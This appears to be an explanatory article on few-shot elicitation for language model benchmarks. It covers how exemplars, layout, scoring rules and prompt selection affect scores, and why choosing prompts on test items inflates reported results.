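# Few-Shot Elicitation for Language Model Benchmarks: How Prompts Are Developed, Tested and Frozen, and How Scores Can Understate Capability

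## Benchmarks, few-shot prompts and elicitation

In few-shot elicitation, an evaluator tests a language model by putting a few solved examples before each test question, so that the model has a pattern to continue, and then counts the correct answers. The count depends on the model, but also on the choice and number of examples, the layout of the text and the method of extracting an answer from the output.

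A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. The input text is called the prompt. To produce a reply, software uses those probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, until it reaches a stopping point. This process does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Solved examples in a prompt affect the reply by changing the text the model has to continue, which changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

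### From an answer to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls the set of tasks an "evaluation". It notes that others call the set a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing. The second usage is more common. Benchmarks that a program can run and mark are popular, especially with organisations short of time or expertise. But *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice published in January 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, describes consistent practices for running them as "only beginning to emerge".

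Automatic marking is difficult because a program that compares strings will treat "54", "54 rolls" and "fifty-four" as three different answers, though all three may be the same correct one. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call this the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, and note that the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the language models being tested.

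Evaluators mostly get round it by narrowing what can count as an answer. For a multiple-choice item they need not let the model write anything at all. They take the prompt *x*, append each option *y* in turn, and add up the log probabilities that the model assigns to the option's *m* tokens:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_0, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The model's answer is taken to be the option with the highest total log-probability. This rule penalises long options, because each extra token adds another negative number to the total. Suppose one option is a single token with probability 0.2, and another is three tokens with probability 0.5 each. The total favours the first option, which has a probability of 0.2 against 0.125 for the second, while an average per token favours the second (0.5 against 0.2). The choice of scoring rule can therefore change whether the same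 model, given the same prompt, is marked correct.

When the model writes out its answer, the evaluator may require an exact match with a reference answer, measure word overlap, or use a second model to grade the output. Grading with a second model introduces errors of its own.

The headline score is usually the proportion of questions answered correctly. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes two quantities that this proportion might estimate: accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, and accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Readers generally want the second, which has wider error bars because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that population.

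### One question, three prompts

Take an invented item from a benchmark of arithmetic word problems. In zero-shot form the model gets the question and nothing else:

```
A baker fills 7 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls.
How many rolls are left?
Answer:
```

The right answer is 54. In three-shot form, three solved examples, or exemplars, come first:

```
A library buys 4 boxes of 9 books and gives away 6 books.
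How many books are left?
Answer: 30

A gardener plants 5 rows of 8 bulbs and 3 bulbs rot.
How many bulbs are left?
Answer: 37

A coach unpacks 6 crates of 10 bottles and hands out 25.
How many bottles are left?
Answer: 35

A baker fills 7 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls.
How many rolls are left?
Answer:
```

The exemplars make the model likely to answer with a bare number, which is easy to mark. Without them, a model might reasonably answer with a full sentence or "54 rolls", which a strict string comparison would mark as wrong.

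The third version keeps the same exemplars and adds a chain of thought, meaning reasoning that the model writes out before its answer:

```
A library buys 4 boxes of 9 books and gives away 6 books.
How many books are left?
Answer: 4 boxes of 9 books make 36 books. 36 - 6 = 30.
The answer is 30.
```

A gardener plants 5 rows of 8 bulbs and 3 bulbs rot.
How many bulbs are left?
Answer: 5 rows of 8 bulbs make 40 bulbs. 40 - 3 = 37.
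The answer is 37.

A coach unpacks 6 crates of 10 bottles and hands out 25.
How many bottles are left?
Answer: 6 crates of 10 bottles make 60 bottles. 60 - 25 = 35.
The answer is 35.

A baker fills 7 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls.
How many rolls are left?
Answer:
```

Under the second prompt, the model has to compute 54 before it writes its first output token. Under the third, it can write down 84 and then run again with 84 in its input. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites theoretical work showing that models of the usual design cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, and that each extra token they write extends what they can compute. Exemplars and chains of thought are separate choices. An evaluator can get written reasoning from a zero-shot prompt by adding an instruction to think step by step, and developers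 now train many models to reason at length before answering, with a setting that controls how much they reason.

### Capability and performance

All of this is elicitation, which means getting a trained model to show a capability. Prompting takes the fewest resources. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, lists several other methods in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, including giving the model a command line or a Python interpreter, drawing many responses and keeping the best, and placing the model inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. Further training on the task can also elicit capabilities.

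A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on the prompt alone. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, correctly answered 14.4% of the factual questions in WebQuestions with no exemplars, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with 64. The weights and questions were the same each time, so the improvement is unlikely to mean that GPT-3 had learned many more facts. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of their answers, may have been unlike the model's training text, and that the exemplars let it adapt.

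Performance is what a model did in one run, with one prompt and one group of settings, while capability is what it can do under some allowed way of prompting or equipping it. Psychologists have long drawn a similar distinction, which Millière and Rathkopf apply to language models. They define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student does well on a test by cheating, or knows the material but panics and fails.

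Whether a model has a capability depends on what the evaluation allows. A model that gets long multiplication wrong unaided but right with a Python interpreter has the capability if the rules permit interpreters. Otherwise, it has not yet been shown to have it. Evaluators often don't state what they allow. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) criticizes them for treating scores as measurements of capability without specifying what capability means for the benchmark, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) finds that researchers report benchmark results as if scores and capabilities were the same thing.

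Millière and Rathkopf describe a case where confusing performance with capability had consequences. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models took the test zero-shot. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the human subjects had seen. The earlier experiment measured performance correctly but was not a fair comparison of capability.

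A lucky success misleads too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a single test can neither establish that a model has a capacity nor prove that it lacks one. Saying that a model "can do" a task is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the model succeeds occasionally or dependably, and most benchmarks record only one outcome for each question, from one fixed wording. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show that two models with the same average may differ in this way, with one succeeding occasionally on many questions and the other dependably on fewer. The first is better for a user who can retry until something works, and the second for a user who needs the right answer every time.

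### Three jobs for data

Evaluators need data for three purposes when they build and test a few-shot prompt. They use some items as exemplars. They use others to choose the prompt, trying several versions on them and keeping the one that does best. They use the rest to compute the reported score. Many academic benchmarks are divided into training, development and test sets, which match these purposes fairly well. The names date from when researchers trained a new model on the training set. In few-shot testing, evaluators don't train a model on that set and only take solved examples from it.

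An item cannot be both an exemplar and a test question, because the prompt would then contain the answer. There is also a statistical reason, which is easier to overlook, for choosing the prompt on different items from those used for the final score.

The GPT-3 evaluation by Brown and colleagues illustrates the three jobs, and its conventions lasted. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain a popular library for running benchmarks, implement many tasks in the same form. For each test item, the GPT-3 researchers drew *K* exemplars at random from the task's training set, separated them with one or two line breaks, and placed the item at the end. *K* ranged from zero to the maximum that fit in the model's 2,048-token context window, which was typically 10 to 100. Larger values usually but not always helped, so when a task had separate development and test sets, the researchers tried a few values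 of *K* on the development set and ran the best one on the test set.

Because each item got its own random draw of exemplars, the researchers chose a layout, a value of *K*, and a scoring rule rather than a single fixed prompt. The development set also helped them choose the scoring rule. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, they divided each option's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer:", because this raised accuracy on development items.

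Many tasks did not come with all three sets in usable form, and the researchers improvised:

| Task | Source of exemplars | Source of the reported score | *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | Training set | Test set | 64 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | Development set | Test set | 70 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | Training set | Development set | 20 |
| Winograd (working out what a pronoun refers to) | The only set there was | The same set | 7 |

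HellaSwag is one of many benchmarks whose owners kept the test set private. Getting a test result required submitting to their server, and GPT-3 was often too big to run there. In those cases, Brown and colleagues reported development-set results. Any choice they had made using those same items, whether of *K* or of wording, affected the published score.

Test-server submissions succeeded for three benchmarks, which allows a rough check for overfitting to the development set. The few-shot average on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, was 73.2 on the development set and 71.8 on the test server. For TriviaQA both figures were 71.2, and for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the score rose slightly from 82.3 to 82.8. Individual SuperGLUE tasks moved more, and in both directions, with one falling from 82.1 to 75.6 and another rising from 75.0 to 80.1. That looks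 more like noise than like a prompt overfitted to its development items. This is only mildly reassuring, because a researcher who tries hundreds of wordings has far more room to overfit than one choosing among a few values of *K*.

### Too high and too low

The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science names overfitting as one of two ways elicitation can misstate what a model can do. If an evaluator tries many prompts on the test items and reports the best result, selection bias makes the score too high, because the chosen prompt did best partly by luck on those items. The guidance counts tuning on the data behind the final result among the "most common and consequential mistakes" in the field. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) found that prompts chosen using only a few examples scored 5 to 7 percentage points lower, on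 average, than the prompt that did best on held-out items. Part of that gap reflects real differences between prompts, but a researcher with only a few examples could not have found the best one. The paper concludes that earlier work had overestimated few-shot ability by using held-out examples to choose prompts.

The other error is under-elicitation, in which a poor prompt fails to bring out a capability the model has, so the score is too low. Biderman and colleagues ran several models zero-shot on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, using two common layouts. In the first, the evaluator scores the text of each possible answer as a continuation of the question. In the second, the prompt lists the options with letters and the evaluator scores the letters. Mistral-7B got 50.1% with the first layout and 72.4% with the second, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%. Nearly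 all the questions have four options, so an evaluator who tried only the lettered layout would have seen Falcon-7B do about as well as random guessing.

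## What the examples in a prompt do, and when they lower scores

Solved examples usually raise a benchmark score, and there are two possible explanations. The model may learn the task from the examples, or it may already have the ability from training, in which case the examples only show which ability the prompt calls for and what an answer should look like. Despite its title, Brown and colleagues' GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, leaves open whether the model learns new tasks from the prompt or recognises patterns it met in training.

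If examples mostly show the model which task to do, a low zero-shot score may only mean that the request was unclear, and a clearer request might work as well as any number of examples.

### Learning a task or locating one

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that exemplars mainly show the model which task to do, out of those it already knows. Ten pairs of sentences cannot teach anyone French, so a model that translates well after seeing ten pairs must have already learned the vocabulary and grammar. If so, the right prompt should work without exemplars. They tested this on French-to-English translation with two smaller versions of GPT-3, scoring the output with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

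| Prompt | Exemplars | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout from the GPT-3 paper, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Layout from the GPT-3 paper, rerun | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| Layout from the GPT-3 paper, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Only the labels "French:" and "English:" | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Only the labels "French:" and "English:" | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Only the labels "French:" and "English:" | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
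| A sentence introducing a masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The larger model scored higher with the two labels and no exemplars than with the original layout and ten exemplars. Adding ten exemplars to the labels raised its score by a tenth of a point, but adding only one lowered it by almost six points. After reading the outputs, Reynolds and McDonell concluded that the model had treated the single exemplar as part of a continuing story, which they call semantic contamination.

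These results cover one task and two models, and they do not rule out a benefit from exemplars. Brown and colleagues had reported a score of 38.3 with 64 exemplars for a model that was apparently the same size, higher than any zero-shot score in the table. The comparison is rough because Reynolds and McDonell could not run 64 exemplars, and their rerun with one exemplar scored well below the published figure.

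GPT-3's score on WebQuestions rose from 14.4% with no exemplar to 41.5% with 64. This also partly supports the location explanation, since the exemplars could not have supplied the missing facts. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, the model's score rose only from 64.3% to 71.2%, which fits the idea that WebQuestions has an unfamiliar style. But one exemplar is enough to show that the task is answering questions, and with one, GPT-3 scored only 25.3% on WebQuestions. The rest of the gain must come from something that one exemplar doesn't convey, most likely the benchmark's conventions about what counts as an answer, which the model would be learning, in a modest sense, from the prompt.

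LAMBADA is harder to read. Each item is a passage with its last word missing, and GPT-3 got 76.2% with no exemplar, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. A model that sees only the passage has no way to tell that the next word must end the sentence, so it gives some probability to words that would carry the sentence on. For the runs with exemplars, Brown and colleagues therefore used a fill-in-the-blank layout, as in this invented item:

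```
Maria had lent her ladder to Tom. To get it back, she rang ____. → Tom
```

After several of these examples, the model tends to write one word that fits the blank. With only one, every size of GPT-3 did worse than with none, perhaps because, as Brown and colleagues suggest, the models need several examples to recognise the pattern. However, the zero-shot run used the plain passage without a blank, so the drop from 76.2% to 72.5% reflects a change of layout as well as the added example and is not clean evidence that one example does harm. The rise from 72.5% to 86.4% is better evidence of the effect of examples, since the layout stayed the same. But the few-shot prompt that raised GPT-3's score ten points over zero-shot lowered the smallest version's score by almost twenty.

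Better evidence for learning comes from tasks whose content cannot have been in the training data. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tests commercial models on invented graphs whose nodes are named after fruit. The model has to name the node two steps to the right, in at most 16 tokens and with no written explanation. With 32 exemplars, GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% right, and a control condition showed that the models were not just eliminating wrong options. Even so, a model could have learned a general skill of tracking positions in training, which the exemplars then brought into use, as the word "elicit" in the title suggests.

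### Choosing and ordering the exemplars

The gain from exemplars varies greatly by task. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, compared zero-shot and few-shot prompts on two Ukrainian-language tasks with seven labels each. Across the ten models that gave usable answers, exemplars raised scores by an average of 23.9 percentage points on sorting news by topic and 3.4 on predicting court case outcomes. Mistral 7B's news score rose from 6.9% to 54.4%. Random guessing would score about 14%, so the model's zero-shot failures probably came more from the form of its answers than from an inability to recognise topics. The small gain on court cases may be partly due to poor exemplars, since Ovcharov had to cut each one to 300 characters.

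Two models scored lower with exemplars on at least one task, but by 2.5 points at most, and none of the drops was statistically significant. Exemplars could lower scores through their content or by making the prompt longer. To separate these effects, Ovcharov left the exemplars in the prompt but blocked one of the two models, Llama 3.3 70B, from attending to them. Its news score rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, compared with 58.3% zero-shot. This suggests that the exemplars' content, rather than their length, lowered the score, though the gain was only seven questions out of 204.

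Adding more exemplars does not always raise scores. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) cites earlier work in which the best number of exemplars was often below the maximum a model could take. When exemplars lower accuracy, the first may cause most of the drop. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) examines models that take images as well as text, and for three of them the first exemplar accounted for 86% to 100% of the total drop.

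Which exemplars a prompt includes can affect scores even when every candidate is correct. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 exemplars from SST-2, a set of sentences to classify as positive or negative. They then edited exemplars to reverse the sentiment and changed the labels to match. For example, they added "I can't say" before praise for a film and labelled the result "negative". With all 32 exemplars edited, Llama-3.1-8B's score on ordinary test sentences fell from 98.2% to 66.0%.

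The model could hardly have mistaken the task, because an instruction naming it accompanied every exemplar. Swapping in irrelevant facts, such as a statement that the sun rises in the east, did much less harm. Qiu and colleagues think that the edited exemplars made reversal look like part of the rule for deciding. This is awkward for a pure location account, since the exemplars changed how the model did a task that the prompt had already named. They define the utility of exemplar *i* in a set *D* as the error it removes:

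$$U(i) = R(D \setminus i) - R(D)$$

Here *R(D)* is the expected error rate with the whole set, and *R(D \ i)* is the rate without exemplar *i*. A negative value means the exemplar raises the expected error rate. The value depends on the other exemplars and on the test questions, so checking that an exemplar is correct is not enough to decide whether to include it.

Lu and colleagues drew attention to the order of exemplars in 2022, and order can still change scores, at least in smaller models. In another run, Qiu and colleagues edited 28 of the 32 exemplars and varied the position of the four originals. Llama-2-7B scored 70.1% with the originals last, next to the question, and 58.1% with them first. Llama-3.1-8B did better with the originals first, scoring 92.8%, compared with 85.2% when they were last. An evaluator who chose an order using one model could therefore put another at a disadvantage.

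The balance of labels among the exemplars can also affect scores. Suppose three of four exemplars are labeled "positive" and the model tends to repeat the most common label. It will do well on positive items and badly on negative ones. A model that always repeated that label would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of positive and negative items, however well it could classify sentiment. Ovcharov credits Zhao and colleagues (2021) with showing that few-shot results depend on the distribution of labels.

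Much of this sensitivity fades in stronger models. In the sentiment experiment, the edited exemplars barely affected the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models. Stronger models may also gain less from good exemplars. On hard logic problems, eight unedited exemplars raised Llama-3.1-70B's score from 58.3% to 75.0%, while Gemma-4-31B's fell from 87.3% to 85.9%.

### Wording, layout and answer format

Wording and layout can matter as much as examples, as the translation scores above show. Before 2025, researchers mostly treated this sensitivity as a weakness of the models. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which Sclar and colleagues found that formatting could make large differences to accuracy and asked evaluators to report results across several plausible formats.

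Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected instead that differences in scores between prompts came from the marking. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates, which varied the instructions, the option labels and the way they asked for the answer. They marked the results by the usual automatic rules and also by having a second model judge whether each answer matched the reference. On the harder part of ARC, Gemma-2-9B scored from 25% to 90% under the automatic rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Under the automatic rules, changing the option labels from letters to numbers was enough to reverse the ranking of four open models. With the judge, the average correlation between those models' rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

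This does not require a second model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the automatic marker could recognise equivalent expressions, and rankings were about as stable under either method.

The study probably overstates how much of the problem is answer matching, because switching to the judge also changes how the model answers. On multiple-choice benchmarks, the usual rule compares the log-probabilities of the options, whereas the judge reads an answer the model has written. Average scores can also stay stable across templates while the results on individual questions change. Human annotators marked 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On ARC, 86% of the questions got the same verdict every time, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, only 52% did. A technical report from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, describes a similar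 pattern. Changes such as adding politeness affected individual responses but had little overall effect, although removing the instructions on answer format did lower scores.

Models still look highly sensitive to prompt details on psychological tests, where questions often have no right answer. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists punctuation and spacing, which include the separators in a few-shot prompt, among the details that can affect responses. It cites work in which changes to option labels, the order of definitions and other small details made models change over 70% of their answers. Hua and colleagues did not vary the exemplars, so their result doesn't show how much sensitivity to exemplar order and selection would fall with better marking.

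### Written reasoning and the start of the answer

An evaluator can also write the first few words of the model's answer and let the model continue. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* by placing "Let's think step by step" after the word "Answer:". On MATH, the score of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from 42.3% to 75.6%. Five exemplars with written solutions took it to 79.0%. But on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the added phrase lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter model from the same series from 36.7% to 3.3%.

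For recent models, examples with written reasoning often improve scores little over a zero-shot prompt, which contains no examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tests this on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Examples with solutions written by stronger models generally led to higher scores than the standard eight examples. They sometimes led to higher scores than zero-shot prompts too, as when Qwen2.5-72B was given six such examples on MATH. Overall, though, zero-shot prompts did as well or better and were much shorter.

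### Models trained to reason at length

Exemplars may lower the scores of models trained to write long reasoning before they answer. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, report that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance, though they give no figures for the loss. They recommend describing the problem and the output format directly, and they rewrote the few-shot prompts of three benchmarks as zero-shot prompts before testing the model.

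In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested how exemplars affect three Qwen3 models and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its outputs). For each question on the 2025 AIME and GPQA Diamond, they retrieved the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 and added them to the prompt with full, high-quality reasoning. Every model scored lower on both benchmarks with exemplars than without them. On the AIME, one exemplar lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, the losses were 1% to 5% with one exemplar and 4% to 8% with three. Unfamiliar style cannot explain the losses in the distilled models, because they had trained on reasoning of the same kind.

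Wang and colleagues found that models often copied steps from an exemplar that resembled the question, and also carried over the wrong idea. In one case, the exemplar involved a ban on adjacent pairs, while the question was about arranging people in a row of chairs so that nobody has neighbours on both sides. The model banned all adjacent pairs, which is a stricter condition than the question required.

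They also let the model write its reasoning with the exemplar present, then removed the exemplar and asked for the final answer. This recovered some of the loss, but the score was still lower than with no exemplar. A longer procedure, in which the model first compares the two problems and extracts a general method, raised GPT-4.1's score on the AIME from 34.0% to 48.0%. So the exemplars did contain something useful, but simply placing them before the question was a poor way to use it.

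Few-shot examples can also lower the scores of other kinds of models. *Absurd World* (2026), which sets reasoning problems in absurd versions of the real world, reports that nearly every model scored lower with few-shot prompts. A later version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 100% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules of the problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is not a reasoning model, fell further on one set of rules, from 89% to 67%.

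Ge and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 up to five exemplars with written solutions, and on the 2024 AIME almost any number helped:

| Exemplars | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 23.3% | 56.7% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| 4 | 23.3% | 43.3% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 43.3% |

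The gains are large even for a test of 30 questions, where each is worth 3.3 points. But the zero-shot baseline of 10.0% looks suspiciously low. The full DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition without exemplars, and 10.0% is far below that even for the much smaller distilled models. Ge and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Guo and colleagues had avoided it for long-reasoning models because it makes them repeat themselves, and had sampled answers at random instead.

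The outputs fit that explanation. Without exemplars, the 32-billion-parameter model's output contained an average of 414 reconsiderations per question, marked by "wait" or similar words. With five exemplars, it contained fewer than three. Ge and colleagues interpret this as overthinking that exemplars prevent. It could equally be a loop that a better decoding setting would have prevented, in which case the exemplars were compensating for a fault in the setup. Ge and colleagues also used a different kind of exemplar, short worked solutions rather than the long reasoning traces that Wang and colleagues chose for their similarity to the question. For now, the stronger case is that exemplars tend to hurt these models when the zero-shot setup is sound. A direct test would run both kinds of exemplar under the same sampling settings.

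### Exemplars as a standard, and copied answers

Some benchmark designers include examples more for consistency than to raise scores. *CME-SpectrumBench* (Wong, Tennyson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can analyse data from condensed-matter physics experiments, such as by finding an electron energy in a noisy grid of intensities. Almost all of its 190 questions come with three solved examples, from which the model must work out a method of analysis. Wong and colleagues chose this design so that results would depend less on the evaluator's skill at writing prompts. The examples take up about 100,000 tokens and the written instructions a few hundred at most, so there is little wording for a skilled evaluator to improve.

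That standardises the prompt but not the rest of the setup. The best average score was 0.34 out of 1 when models read the data directly, and 0.46 when they could use a Python interpreter. Wong and colleagues could not test whether three was a good number of examples, because adding more would have meant a longer prompt or coarser data.

In preliminary tests, models sometimes repeated an answer from the examples instead of analysing the new data. Wong and colleagues therefore made sure that the correct answer never matched an example's answer, so that copying could not earn full marks. This stops copying from inflating the score, but if a model copies an answer when it could have analysed the data, the examples still make its score too low.

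## Why prompts are chosen on data other than the test data

Wording, exemplars and their order can all change a score, so an evaluator who wants a fair result will usually try several prompts and keep the one that does best. Reporting the best prompt's score from that comparison is a mistake, because it is too high on average, even when the marking is flawless and every prompt is reasonable.

### The best of twenty equal prompts

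Suppose an evaluator writes 20 prompts, each of which would get exactly 60% of questions right over an endless supply of similar questions, and runs them all on a 100-item test. The scores will differ anyway, because some prompts will happen to suit those 100 items. For a prompt with true accuracy *p* on *n* items, the typical size of this chance variation is the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.049$$

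That is 4.9 percentage points. With a single prompt it does no systematic harm, since the score is about as likely to be too low as too high. But an evaluator who keeps the best of 20 scores keeps the one with the largest upward error. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest of *K* errors lies on average κ standard errors above zero, where κ depends only on *K* and is about 1.87 for 20 prompts:

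$$E[\text{best score}] = p + \kappa_K \cdot \text{SE} \approx 60\% + 1.87 \times 4.9 \approx 69\%$$

The same prompt should score 60% on average on new items. The extra nine points are selection bias, which statisticians also call the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

A longer test shrinks the bias, but only with the square root of its length. With 1,000 items the standard error is 1.55 points and the excess about 2.9. Trying more prompts increases the bias, though more and more slowly:

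| Prompts tried | κ | Excess, 100 items | Excess, 1,000 items | Excess, 100 items, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 points | 0.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.7 points | 1.8 points | 4.0 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.1 points | 2.9 points | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.3 points | 3.9 points | 8.7 points |

A common shortcut replaces κ with √(2 ln *K*), which is much too large when there are few prompts. For four candidate prompts, it gives 1.67 when the correct value is 1.03, as *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) points out.

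The last column of the table allows for the fact that all the prompts face the same items. If the 100 items happen to be easy ones, every score goes up together, and luck that all the prompts share cannot put one ahead of another. To see the effect, split each prompt's error into a shared part *C* and a separate part *Z*, both with mean zero and standard deviation one, and let ρ be the correlation between any two prompts' errors:

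$$\text{score}_k = p + \text{SE}\left(\sqrt{\rho}\, C + \sqrt{1-\rho}\, Z_k\right)$$

Choosing the highest score means choosing the highest *Z*, because *C* is the same for every prompt. *C* averages zero, so the expected excess is

$$\kappa_K \cdot \text{SE} \cdot \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

If the prompts have a correlation of 0.5, the nine-point excess for 20 prompts falls to about 6.5 points. Prompts that differ only by a comma might have a correlation of 0.95, which would reduce the excess to about two points.

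A simulation in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) agrees well with the formula. Every candidate had the same true accuracy, about 59.6%, and the test had 500 items. The best score among 20 candidates exceeded the true accuracy by 3.7 points on average. The formula predicts 4.1 points if errors are independent, but the simulated items varied in difficulty, which implies a correlation of about 0.23 between candidates and lowers the prediction to 3.6.

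Zhang and colleagues also compared two equally good systems, one with 50 candidates and the other with three. The system with 50 had the higher best score 94% of the time. When two laboratories report best-of-many scores on the same test, the difference between them therefore partly reflects how many prompts each laboratory tried.

The winning prompt's score is biased as an estimate of accuracy on similar questions in general. If someone cared only about those 100 questions, and the model always gave the same output for the same input, the score would need no correction, because the prompt got 69 of them right.

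Choosing the model with the highest score tends to inflate the reported result, just as choosing the prompt with the highest score does. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. The leaderboard had 173 entries at the time, and they estimate that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. Most entries are well behind the leaders, and systems tend to succeed on the same tasks, so this estimate is lower than the roughly five points that treating all entries as equal and independent would have given. Still, seven of the 13 increases in the record during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Keeping the tasks private would not help, because this bias comes from ranking noisy scores and can arise without any knowledge of the questions.

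### What separate items repair

Real prompts are not equally good, and choosing among them is worthwhile. Let their true accuracies vary around 60% with a standard deviation of *s*, and let *e* be the standard error of each score. If the errors are independent and both kinds of variation are roughly normal, the best-looking prompt leads the group's average by

$$\kappa_K \sqrt{s^2 + e^2}$$

and the part of this lead that is real is, on average, the fraction

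$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

Hu and Tang apply a version of this rule to rewritten prompts. Animal breeders use the rule to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. With 20 prompts, 100 items and *s* equal to three points, the winning prompt appears to score 70.7%, but its true accuracy is 62.9% on average. The evaluator would therefore report a gain of almost eleven points when the real gain from choosing that prompt is almost three.

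The development set and the test set have to be separate because a prompt chosen for its high score usually owes part of that score to luck. Running the chosen prompt once on new items removes this bias from the reported score, since the luck does not carry over. The new score still has a standard error, but its errors average out to zero.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the data are split in prompt engineering to keep the choice of prompt from biasing the estimate of how well that prompt works, not to stop the model from memorising the data. The split is therefore needed even when the model's weights never change and it cannot learn the items.

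The number of development items strongly affects how misleading the development score is. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used 24 tasks to choose a prompt for a system that researches questions and writes reports. The prompt also raised the average reward on 500 held-out tasks, from 0.702 to 0.781, but this gain was smaller than the gain on the 24 tasks.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of models that check clinical notes, reports improvements of five to seven points on 20 consultations that did not appear on 47 held-out ones. The worst result is in *MAGE* (2026), where prompts that an automatic optimiser had developed on 30 examples scored 34.0% on the test, against 62.4% for the starting prompt. The test had only 50 questions, but the drop is too large to be sampling error.

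With more development items, a prompt can score nearly as well on new items as on those used to refine it. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) refined prompts on 150 hospital discharge notes and found similar agreement scores on another 150.

A small development set also leads to poor choices of prompt, and a clean test can't fix them, though it does reveal them. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) rescored about a dozen candidate prompts for each of 35 combinations of model and benchmark. The small-sample scores that had guided the search had a median correlation of only 0.20 with scores on rows the search had not used. In the median case, the chosen prompt beat the average candidate by 1.7 points.

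### Repeated looks at the same items

The calculation for 20 prompts assumes that the evaluator wrote all of them before seeing any scores. In practice, people run a prompt, look at the results, revise it and run it again, so each new version draws on some information about the test items. An evaluator who finds three questions about percentages among the errors will add an instruction about percentages. After that, results on those three questions are weak evidence of how the prompt handles questions that nobody has looked at.

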